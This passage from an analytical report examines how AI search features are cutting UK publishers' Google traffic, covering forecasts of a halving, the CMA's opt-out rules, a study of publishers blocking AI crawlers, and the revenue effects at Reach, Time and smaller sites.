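Some publishers plan for a worse outcome than they expect. As a stress test, Time magazine has a dashboard that shows its business without any Google traffic. An executive at a second lifestyle publisher, whose Google traffic had fallen by about 60% in two years, argued for planning as if it will reach zero, so that any remaining traffic is a bonus. Internal forecasts made this way will tend to be pessimistic.

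The table makes the main forecasts comparable. Its last column assumes that traffic followed the AOP's path until each of the other forecasts began.

| Forecast | Starting point | Predicted fall | Yearly rate | First quarter below half of early 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOP | Q1 2025 | 52% by Q3 2027 | 25.5% | Q3 2027 |
| Reuters Institute survey | End of 2025 | 43% in three years | 17% | Q3 2028 |
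| Lifestyle publisher, if the loss takes three years | Mid-2026 | 30% to 40% | 11% to 16% | Q2 2028 to Q1 2029 |
| Lifestyle publisher, if the loss is complete by the end of 2027 | Mid-2026 | 30% to 40% | 21% to 29% | Q2 to Q4 2027 |

The two lifestyle rows use the same total loss, but the halving happens up to five quarters earlier if clicks fall as fast as AI Mode spreads. In that case the model gives almost the same date as the AOP, using a different method.

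David Buttle, who produced the AOP's figure, has since published *From Search Risk to Agentic Risk*, a report on how AI will disrupt journalism over the next three years. He bases his argument on the incentives of the companies that run search. Google's AI products still send publishers some visits in return for their content, while ChatGPT and similar services try to meet people's needs inside their own apps. Buttle expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years. His argument is a reason to think the decline will stop before traffic reaches zero, but it can't be used to predict when traffic will halve.

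He explained the reasoning further in Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. In his view, Google would rather send publishers enough visits to make them agree to let it use their content than pay them for each use. If he is right, Google has an interest in slowing the decline. How much it needs to do so depends on publishers' alternatives, because a publisher with no better option may accept very little traffic.

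### Google's changes to its results page

Google doesn't seem to have made AI Mode the default so far. It announced changes to its search engine on 19 May 2026, and the CMA warned two weeks later that they could "fundamentally change how search results are presented" in the UK. But in a Digiday article published on 3 December, publishers still said they feared AI answers becoming more of a default.

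Google could also increase AI Mode's share of searches gradually, without announcing a switch, by encouraging people to continue there from an AI Overview. It told the CMA that the two features increasingly work as one product, because users can move from an Overview into AI Mode without losing the context of their question. Publishers would find a gradual change harder to spot in their data than an announced switch, because Google combines the clicks from both features.

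AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by June 2026, and AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. It is hard to tell from these numbers what share of searches use each feature, because someone who opens AI Mode once a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

AI Mode would have to spread very fast to sustain the AOP's rate of decline by itself. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people in AI Mode made 31% fewer clicks per search than people using ordinary Google with its Overviews. To reduce traffic by 25.5% in a year, Google would have to move about 83% of all searches from ordinary results to AI Mode in that time, and it could do this only once. The 31% figure comes from the least reliable part of the experiment, but even if the true drop were much larger, the rollout would have to be rapid.

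News publishers have more to fear from AI Mode than from Overviews, which Google has mostly kept away from breaking news. An executive quoted in Digiday's *The winners and losers of Google’s AI Mode* found in May 2025 that AI Mode could supply information from a news report ten minutes after its publication. If many people started following the news that way, news publishers could lose search traffic faster than those in the AOP study, whose visits from Google fell by around 5% in the quarter. (The 7.1% covers all eight groups, including the consumer and B2B publishers.)

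The decline might also slow because Google has started placing Top Stories, its row of links to recent news articles, inside some AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that NewzDash found this in 17.46% of the UK results it tracked that contained Top Stories. NewzDash didn't publish its sample size or dates with the figure. A head of search at a news publisher told Digiday that these links must bring some clicks, though nobody has shown how many.

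Top Stories links inside an Overview may not bring publishers extra clicks. NewzDash also found that when Top Stories appeared inside an Overview, the usual separate row was missing from the page, so Google may just have moved the same links. News publishers would gain only if people click the links more often there, and could lose traffic if readers stop at the summary.

Google has also made links in its AI answers more frequent and more prominent. It lets people choose favourite news sites, which then appear more often. People are twice as likely to click through to a site they have chosen, according to a Google blog post cited by Digiday. The feature's own effect is probably smaller, because people choose sites they already like. Established newspapers with loyal readers seem likely to gain most. Their competitors could lose visits as a result, so the feature might help the AOP's members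 without slowing the decline for publishers in general.

Ordinary ranking changes can have a larger effect than any of this. Reddit lost an estimated 25% of its monthly visits from Google after a ranking update in November 2026, according to Digiday, which is almost exactly the loss the AOP expects over a year. If Google sent some of those visits to publishers instead, their traffic could rise for a while even as AI answers spread. An update that lowered publishers' rankings could bring the halving forward by several quarters.

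### The British opt-out

The CMA's decision of 3 June 2026 gave publishers a new way to respond to AI answers. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI, explain how it uses that content, and provide figures on how people interact with it. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way for readers to reach them.

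The full decision lets publishers refuse "grounding", which means using a page to support an AI answer when someone searches. They can also refuse training, including fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model to a particular task. Google doesn't have to remove material it has already used to train its models, and it may still use copies of a publisher's pages in open-source datasets. It can't punish a publisher for opting out by ranking its pages lower in ordinary search results, in the UK or elsewhere.

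The rules took effect in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the requirement, and Google starts testing the opt-out with UK sites that week |
| 17 June 2026 | Date from which Google said it would act on opt-outs |
| 31 August 2026 | Google makes the opt-out available worldwide |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the requirement comes into force, including the duty to provide click data |
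| 3 March 2027 | Deadline for letting publishers withdraw individual pages from AI answers |

The opt-out is a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. Sites are included by default. A single setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in the others. Publishers had asked for separate controls, but the CMA thought these would be more onerous for Google and might make the choice too complicated. The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body for magazines, is still pressing for them, arguing that the same article might lose a visit to an AI Overview and gain one from a longer conversation in AI Mode.

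No leading British publisher appears to have used the setting yet. In the autumn, the Daily Mail was discussing it, and The Economist's head of generative AI didn't believe his company had tested it. Chris Dicker of Candr Media told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until they see how many clicks AI features send them. He also expected publishers to avoid experiments around Black Friday, when many earn a lot from shopping articles.

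The click data became available at the start of December, but it may not persuade many publishers to opt out of AI answers. Four people in the industry told Digiday that even very low click rates wouldn't persuade them to do so. Barry Adams, the search consultant, doesn't expect many opt-outs either. Some publishers now sell advertisers help with appearing in AI answers, which is hard to do while keeping their own sites out. Google's reports to the CMA must include figures on the use of its controls, which should eventually provide better evidence than interviews.

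Opting out of Overviews may also cost publishers money. In July, Tobitt (2026) wrote in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers that did so from its trial AI deals. A publisher hoping for one of those deals would then have to choose between payment and control over its content, which would somewhat weaken the CMA's argument that the opt-out improves publishers' bargaining position.

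The Top Stories links make opting out even riskier for news publishers. John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, thinks a site that leaves AI Overviews will probably also disappear from any Top Stories row inside them. Google hasn't confirmed this. If he is right, a news site that opts out would lose its chance of a Top Stories link in about one in six of the UK results that have Top Stories. Those results don't have a separate Top Stories row where the site could appear instead.

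Press Gazette points out that Google added these links shortly after the CMA ordered the opt-out. The timing doesn't prove that Google intended to discourage publishers from opting out. The CMA forbids Google from showing a publisher's content differently in ordinary results because the publisher has opted out, but this rule applies only outside the AI features. Top Stories used to be clearly outside them. The CMA may now have to decide whether the rule covers a row of ordinary news links inside an AI Overview.

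### Why one opt-out may not bring the clicks back

If one publisher opts out, the AI answer above its link will usually stay, because Google can write it from other newspapers, Wikipedia, Reddit or a website that has summarised the publisher's own article.

Suppose a publisher would get 100 clicks from a set of searches if there were no AI Overviews. With Overviews it gets 60, including five from links inside them. If it opts out alone, it loses those five and keeps 55, or perhaps a few more if some readers click its ordinary link instead. It doesn't recover the 40 clicks it lost to Overviews. If every useful source opted out and Google stopped showing an Overview, the publisher would get its 100 clicks back. So publishers might all gain if they opted out together, even though the first to opt out would lose clicks.

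Southern found a possible increase in clicks on ordinary listings at the one site that tested the opt-out. That increase would need to be large to offset the estimated 21% of clicks that came from AI features. One site's result can't show what would happen at a national newspaper, where rivals cover most of the same stories.

The CMA was aware of at least part of this problem. It gave the opt-out to every publisher whose content appears in AI answers shown to UK users, including foreign ones, partly because visits might otherwise go to rivals that had no right to opt out. But rivals that choose not to opt out can take those visits just as easily. Competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, who worked at Google until 2022, argued in a paper this spring that an opt-out would be ineffective at protecting publishers' businesses. The CMA acknowledged concerns that publishers might feel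 unable to opt out, and said it would monitor the effects and consider further measures on fair payment if necessary.

Stuart Forrest, formerly of Bauer, would have preferred an opt-in. He says in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that Google would then have had to persuade publishers that taking part was worthwhile. Google would have started with no publishers in its answers, instead of all of them.

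The page-level control due in March 2027 is more promising. A publisher could withdraw an exclusive interview, which other sites can't easily replace, and leave its recipes in. It could also withdraw a random half of its how-to guides and compare the two halves, which would show the effect of opting out without risking the whole site. Publishers would have two full quarters to use the control before the AOP's deadline, which is enough time for some useful experiments but probably not for total search traffic to recover.

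Fairer payment for content wouldn't necessarily bring visits back. If Buttle is right that Google sends traffic partly to avoid paying for content, a rule requiring payment could give it less reason to do so. Publishers might be better off and still lose half their search visits by the third quarter of 2027.

### What happened when publishers blocked AI crawlers

Publishers have tried refusing AI companies before. From mid-2023, many of them used robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit, to ask companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to crawl their sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) measured how these publishers' traffic changed afterwards. About three quarters of the 30 newspaper websites in its main sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

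The newspapers did this at different times, which made a comparison possible. Zhao and Berman took the change in weekly visits after a newspaper started blocking and compared it with the change over the same weeks at newspapers that hadn't yet blocked or never did. In the latest version of the paper, from April 2026, they find that blocking reduced visits by about 7% within six weeks. (The resemblance to the AOP's 7.1% is a coincidence.)

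Three separate sources of traffic data gave similar results, including one that tracks the browsing of real households, so the fall probably wasn't just a drop in visits from bots. But only one of the three estimates is clearly different from zero, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. It was also limited to large publishers, with no clear effect outside the top 50.

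Zhao and Berman suggest that AI systems mentioned the newspapers less often after they blocked the crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. This is possible, but a 7% drop in traffic seems large for six weeks in 2023, when AI systems sent hardly any visitors to news sites. The newspapers that blocked crawlers weren't already losing traffic faster than the others, and most made no other change to their robots.txt files at the time. The two groups could still have differed in some other way, such as how they promoted their articles.

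Even if the 7% is right, it is weak evidence about the effect of opting out of AI Overviews. Zhao and Berman's main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google launched Overviews in the United States. The newspapers were mostly blocking companies other than Google and stayed in Google's ordinary search results throughout. Blocking ChatGPT's crawler might make people forget about a newspaper, but it doesn't affect what appears above that newspaper's link on Google. Opting out of Overviews removes links from a page that already sends the publisher many of its readers, so the loss could be larger and more immediate. The study also measured visits from all sources, while the AOP's forecast covers only search.

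In the paper, unpaid search visits to the 30 newspapers were broadly stable until May 2024 and declined afterwards, which is one reason to doubt that search traffic was always going to fall like this. Google also made a major ranking change that August, so Overviews may not be the only cause.

The newspapers also added many more interactive features than retail websites did, and these are harder for an AI system to reproduce than text. Zhao and Berman don't show that this brought in more readers. The lifestyle publisher with the AI Mode model is trying to make its titles better known, because someone who searches for a magazine by name is likely to click through to it. That could protect some of its visits from AI answers, but building a reputation usually takes longer than the three quarters left before the AOP's deadline.

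## What would a halving cost publishers?

A publisher that lost half its search traffic would lose less than half its income, and some publishers would barely notice. The cost depends on how many of its pageviews come from Google Search, how much it earns per thousand pageviews, and how much of its revenue has nothing to do with pageviews:

digital revenue = (pageviews ÷ 1,000) × income per thousand + other revenue

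A hypothetical publisher has a billion pageviews a year, 30% of them from Google Search. It earns £8m from programmatic advertising, at £8 per thousand pageviews, and £2m from subscriptions and sponsorship. If its search traffic halves, its pageviews fall by 15% and it loses £1.2m, or 12% of its revenue. The table shows how the loss changes under other assumptions.

| Made-up publisher | Revenue before | Loss | Share of revenue |
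|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £10m | £1.2m | 12% |
| Search supplies 60% of pageviews | £10m | £2.4m | 24% |
| Search supplies 90%, and there is no other revenue | £8m | £3.6m | 45% |
| Other revenue is £12m instead of £2m | £20m | £1.2m | 6% |
| Income per thousand rises from £8 to £9.41 | £10m | None | 0% |

The effect on profit is larger, because a newsroom costs the same to run however many people read its stories. If the publisher in the first row made a profit of £1m, the halving would leave it with a loss of £200,000 unless it cut costs.

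Real publishers' dependence on search varies just as widely. Future gets 27% of its sessions from Google Search, while some small sites get up to 90% of their traffic from search. Carly Steven told Tobitt in February 2026 that more than half of the Daily Mail's users come directly, and that most of its search visits come from people who typed the paper's name. She said AI Overviews had therefore had only a small effect on the Mail's total traffic.

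The formula probably overstates the "other revenue" a little. Sponsors may pay less to reach a smaller audience, and a publisher with fewer visitors from Google has fewer people to turn into subscribers.

### Reach's first half of 2026

Reach has already lost a larger share of its Google traffic than the AOP forecasts. In the first half of 2026, its Google referrals fell by 55% and pageviews on its sites by 40%, but its digital revenue fell by only 11.4%, from £61.1m to £54.2m. Revenue per thousand pageviews rose by 49%, according to Tobitt, which is consistent with the smaller fall in revenue (0.60 × 1.49 = 0.894).

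That means Reach almost certainly calculates the 49% by dividing all its digital revenue by the pageviews on its own sites. That revenue includes money it earns elsewhere, such as from videos on social media, so advertisers weren't paying 49% more to appear beside its articles.

Part of the rise in revenue per thousand pageviews would have happened even if Reach had become no better at selling. Reach divides digital revenue into "indirect" revenue, which is programmatic advertising plus income from social media, and "direct" revenue, which depends less on volume. In its half-year results, indirect revenue fell by 16.2% and direct revenue by 3.9%. Digital revenue as a whole fell by 11.4%, which implies that direct revenue was about 39% of the total a year earlier. If direct revenue had stayed the same and indirect revenue had fallen by 40%, as pageviews did, digital revenue would have dropped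 by 24% and revenue per thousand pageviews would have risen by 26%.

So the lost traffic alone explains about half of the 49%. The rest is real improvement, which halved the damage. Growth in income from social media and other platforms reduced the fall in indirect revenue, and direct revenue outside Reach's local business grew by 6%.

Other income may now be making up for less of the lost traffic. Reach's digital revenue fell 8.1% year on year in the first quarter, 14.5% in the second and more than 20% in the third. A sudden drop in traffic partway through the winter could explain the steeper fall in the second quarter, but not the even steeper one in the third. The third quarter of 2025 wasn't an unusually strong basis for comparison either. Reach's *Q3 Trading update* (2025) gives digital growth of 2.1% for that quarter and 1.9% for the first nine months of the year. Either traffic fell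 again or other income stopped growing fast enough to compensate.

Reach lost more revenue from print than from the fall in Google traffic in the first half of 2026. Print revenue fell by £16.1m and digital revenue by £6.9m, so print accounted for about 70% of the total fall. The number of newspapers sold fell by 22%. Print circulation has been shrinking for many years, for reasons that have little to do with search traffic. The entire fall in digital revenue was less than 3% of Reach's total revenue a year earlier.

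Because Reach cut its operating costs by 10.3%, its adjusted operating profit fell by only 4.1%, to £43.0m. After one-off costs, mainly for closing two printing sites and restructuring, it made an operating loss of £43.5m. It halved its interim dividend, and its shares fell by nearly a quarter after the results.

### The September job cuts

Reach's staff learned on 16 September that some of the company's next savings would come from a net cut of about 160 editorial jobs. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*, reported that the company plans to cut about 220 jobs and create 60. It is also closing three websites: Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo.

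David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, told staff the new jobs are meant to increase digital revenue, particularly from subscriptions and longer videos. Reach will now judge its journalism mainly by "active engaged time", meaning how long people spend reading or watching, instead of by pageviews. Higgerson gave a different reason for closing the three websites, saying Reach isn't the dominant local publisher in those areas. He said it nearly always is elsewhere, "even after the page view declines we have seen this year".

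Google does not account for all these job losses. LBC's *Reach sales slide as online views dented by Google AI answers* mentions an earlier plan, from September 2025, to cut more than 320 journalism jobs. Reach's pageviews had fallen by only 1% over the first nine months of that year. Print revenue was already shrinking, and Reach owes £57m in pension deficit payments in 2026. The collapse in traffic worsened an existing problem and probably made it harder to defend jobs that existed to produce large numbers of articles.

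### Revenue at other large publishers

Reach's 11.4% compares badly with the AOP's own revenue survey. The AOP and the accounting firm Deloitte collect figures every quarter from 13 UK publishers, nine serving consumers and four serving businesses. *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that these publishers' digital revenue fell by 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026, after four quarters of growth. The article appeared on 28 July, eight days after the halving forecast.

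Revenue grew at eight of the 13 publishers (62%). The AOP concludes that a minority with heavy losses caused the overall fall. That must be right, but in a sample this small, one large publisher could account for most of those losses.

Display advertising (the banners and boxes around articles) grew by 5.06%, more than any other category. This is some evidence that advertising income doesn't have to fall with search traffic. Tobitt suggests the growth came from more premium deals, which publishers sell directly to advertisers. Publishers can charge much more for these than for programmatic advertising, so they can earn more from fewer pageviews, at least while advertisers still want their audience.

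The results of the next survey were slightly better. Press Gazette's *UK online publishers report revenue decline despite subscription and display growth* (2026) reports that revenue fell by 1.5% to £155m in the second quarter, although display advertising rose by 4.5% to £54m. Reeves said that "digital revenues are largely holding steady over a rolling 12-month period".

On these figures, halving Google search traffic would reduce the 13 publishers' display income by 13.5%, or about £7m a quarter, which is just under 5% of their digital revenue. This rough estimate assumes that the publishers get 27% of their traffic from Google Search, as Future does, and that display income falls in line with pageviews. It leaves out commission on sales through shopping links, so the true cost could be somewhat higher, though still far below half of digital revenue.

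Time magazine expects to lose very little. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told Digiday that Time's dashboard shows only a small effect on the business when the company switches off all Google traffic. That is a far harsher test than a halving, since Similarweb estimates that Google supplies 51% of Time's traffic. Howard attributes the small effect to Time now earning most of its revenue from sponsorship of its franchises, branded content and advertising on social media. Time's advertising revenue grew by 22% in 2025.

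If only a tenth of Time's revenue depended on pageviews, losing all its Google traffic would cost it about 5% of its revenue. That would fit Howard's description, but he gave no figures. The dashboard also can't be used to predict what sponsors would do. They pay partly for Time's reputation, which might be worth less to them if it lost half its readers.

Two other large companies have recently lost about a quarter of an audience without a similar fall in revenue. Visits to the main brands of People Inc, an American magazine publisher, fell by 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Digiday reports. The company's digital advertising fell by 8%, but its digital revenue grew by 2%. The Sun's monthly users fell by 26% in the year to September, while advertising revenue at the News Corp division that includes it fell by 2%. That division also includes The Times and the New York Post, so The Sun's own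 advertising revenue may have fallen by more.

### Small publishers

Small websites that depend on advertising are closer to the third row of the table. *One-third of indie publishers could shut down by next year*, published by The Media Leader in September 2025, contains the best-known warning about them. Chris Dicker of Candr Media, a board member of the Independent Publishers Alliance, estimated that about 100 of the 300 websites owned by the Alliance's members were unlikely to survive the next 15 months if nothing changed.

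Nobody surveyed the 300 sites, and Dicker didn't explain how he reached the number. The Alliance was campaigning for regulation at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The headline is less precise than the estimate, because Dicker was counting websites and one publisher may own several. The 15-month period he gave ends at the end of 2026, but there doesn't appear to be a public count of the sites that have closed.

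Still, Dicker said some sites had already shut and that his own company had laid people off. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* mentions publishers that lost 20%, 30% or even 90% of their traffic and revenue in a year. These publishers chose to speak up and are probably not typical, but a site in the table's third row would lose 45% of its revenue from a halving alone.

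Small sites may also earn less from each pageview they keep. Adam Foley, who runs the advertising agency Bountiful Cow, told The Media Leader that the large number of AI-written pages is pushing down advertising prices while traffic falls. Some publishers respond by adding more advertisements to each page, which drives readers away, so they add still more. Foley called this "a bit of a death spiral". Reach can offset lower traffic with video and direct sales to big advertisers, options that a site with three employees mostly lacks.

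### Is the AOP's advice any good?

Reeves warned against publishing more in declining categories, said content with "an explicit point of view" was the most resistant to AI, and suggested giving ordinary news reports more of a human touch.

The advice against publishing more seems sound, because extra how-to guides would compete for a shrinking number of clicks, and programmatic advertising pays too little per page to make them worthwhile for long. Reach has come to the same conclusion after years of publishing in bulk, but it announced the change only in July, so it is too early to tell from its results whether the new approach works.

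Publishing more opinion would do little for search traffic. In the AOP study, visits from Google to opinion pieces rose by 4% in the quarter, while visits to reportage fell by 4%. If a publisher had moved a tenth of its search visits from reportage to opinion, its total would have been only 0.8 percentage points higher, against an overall fall of 7.1%. Moving the same share from how-to guides to opinion would have added about 2.4 points. Both estimates assume that publishing more columns would attract more readers, but people don't often search for opinions the way they search for recipes.

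The better argument for distinctive journalism is that people might pay for it, as Higgerson said in September in an interview with Tobitt (2026), *Reach online subs have 'opened door' to more court and investigative reporting*. An investigation costs far more to produce than a rewritten celebrity story, and a few pounds of advertising won't cover it, so distinctive journalism makes financial sense mainly for publishers that can sell subscriptions or sponsorship.

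### What subscriptions and AI licensing have replaced so far

Reach had 50,000 paying digital subscribers across 19 titles by August 2026, less than nine months after it began introducing subscriptions (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach hits 50,000 paid subscribers in under nine months*). At a hypothetical £5 a month each, they would bring in £1.5m over six months, about a fifth of the digital revenue Reach lost in the first half of the year. Reach would need about 230,000 subscribers at that price to replace all the lost revenue.

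Newsquest's growth in online subscriptions has not yet made up for falls in its other revenue. Press Gazette's *Newsquest grows profit as online subscribers rise to 159,000* reports that online subscription revenue rose 20% in 2025, but total revenue fell by £9m, to £192m. Profit before interest, tax and similar charges grew slightly, to £43.4m.

Newsquest's American owner, USA Today Co, is less exposed to lost clicks than Reach. USA Today Co's indirect advertising revenue fell by 32% in the third quarter of 2026 but makes up less than 5% of the business, according to Benzinga's *USA Today Co Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That fall cost the company at most about 2% of its revenue. Total revenue fell by 7.4%, so most of the decline came from other parts of the business.

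Across the 13 publishers in the AOP's survey, subscription revenue grew by 2.5% in the second quarter, to £58m, a small gain of about £1.4m. The New York Times's revenue from digital subscriptions rose by 14.6% in the third quarter, to $421m, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times boosts digital subscribers by 420,000 in three months* (2026). But the New York Times has 13.8 million subscribers and a worldwide audience, so its growth is a poor guide to what the Liverpool Echo can expect.

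AI licensing, in which AI companies pay to use publishers' articles, has earned a few publishers large sums. Reuters made about $19m from it in the third quarter of 2026, Digiday reports, but this came from one-off transactions, and Reuters expects roughly no growth in total revenue in the fourth quarter. People Inc's licensing revenue rose by 49%, mostly because of Apple News and other deals that don't involve AI.

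Reach recently signed a licensing agreement with what Daily Business calls "a major tech platform". The company hasn't said how much the agreement is worth, and its digital revenue still fell by more than a fifth that quarter.

The AOP's survey counts AI licensing as "miscellaneous" revenue, along with sales of reader data and some other income. This category fell by £3.9m, or 29.8%, in the second quarter, which is more than the total fall in digital revenue. The survey doesn't separate licensing from the rest, so licensing revenue may have grown while other income in the category fell. But licensing clearly wasn't bringing these publishers enough to make up for their other losses. Most small publishers have no licensing deals, partly because, as The Media Leader notes, they are too small for AI companies to need their content or worry about being sued by them.
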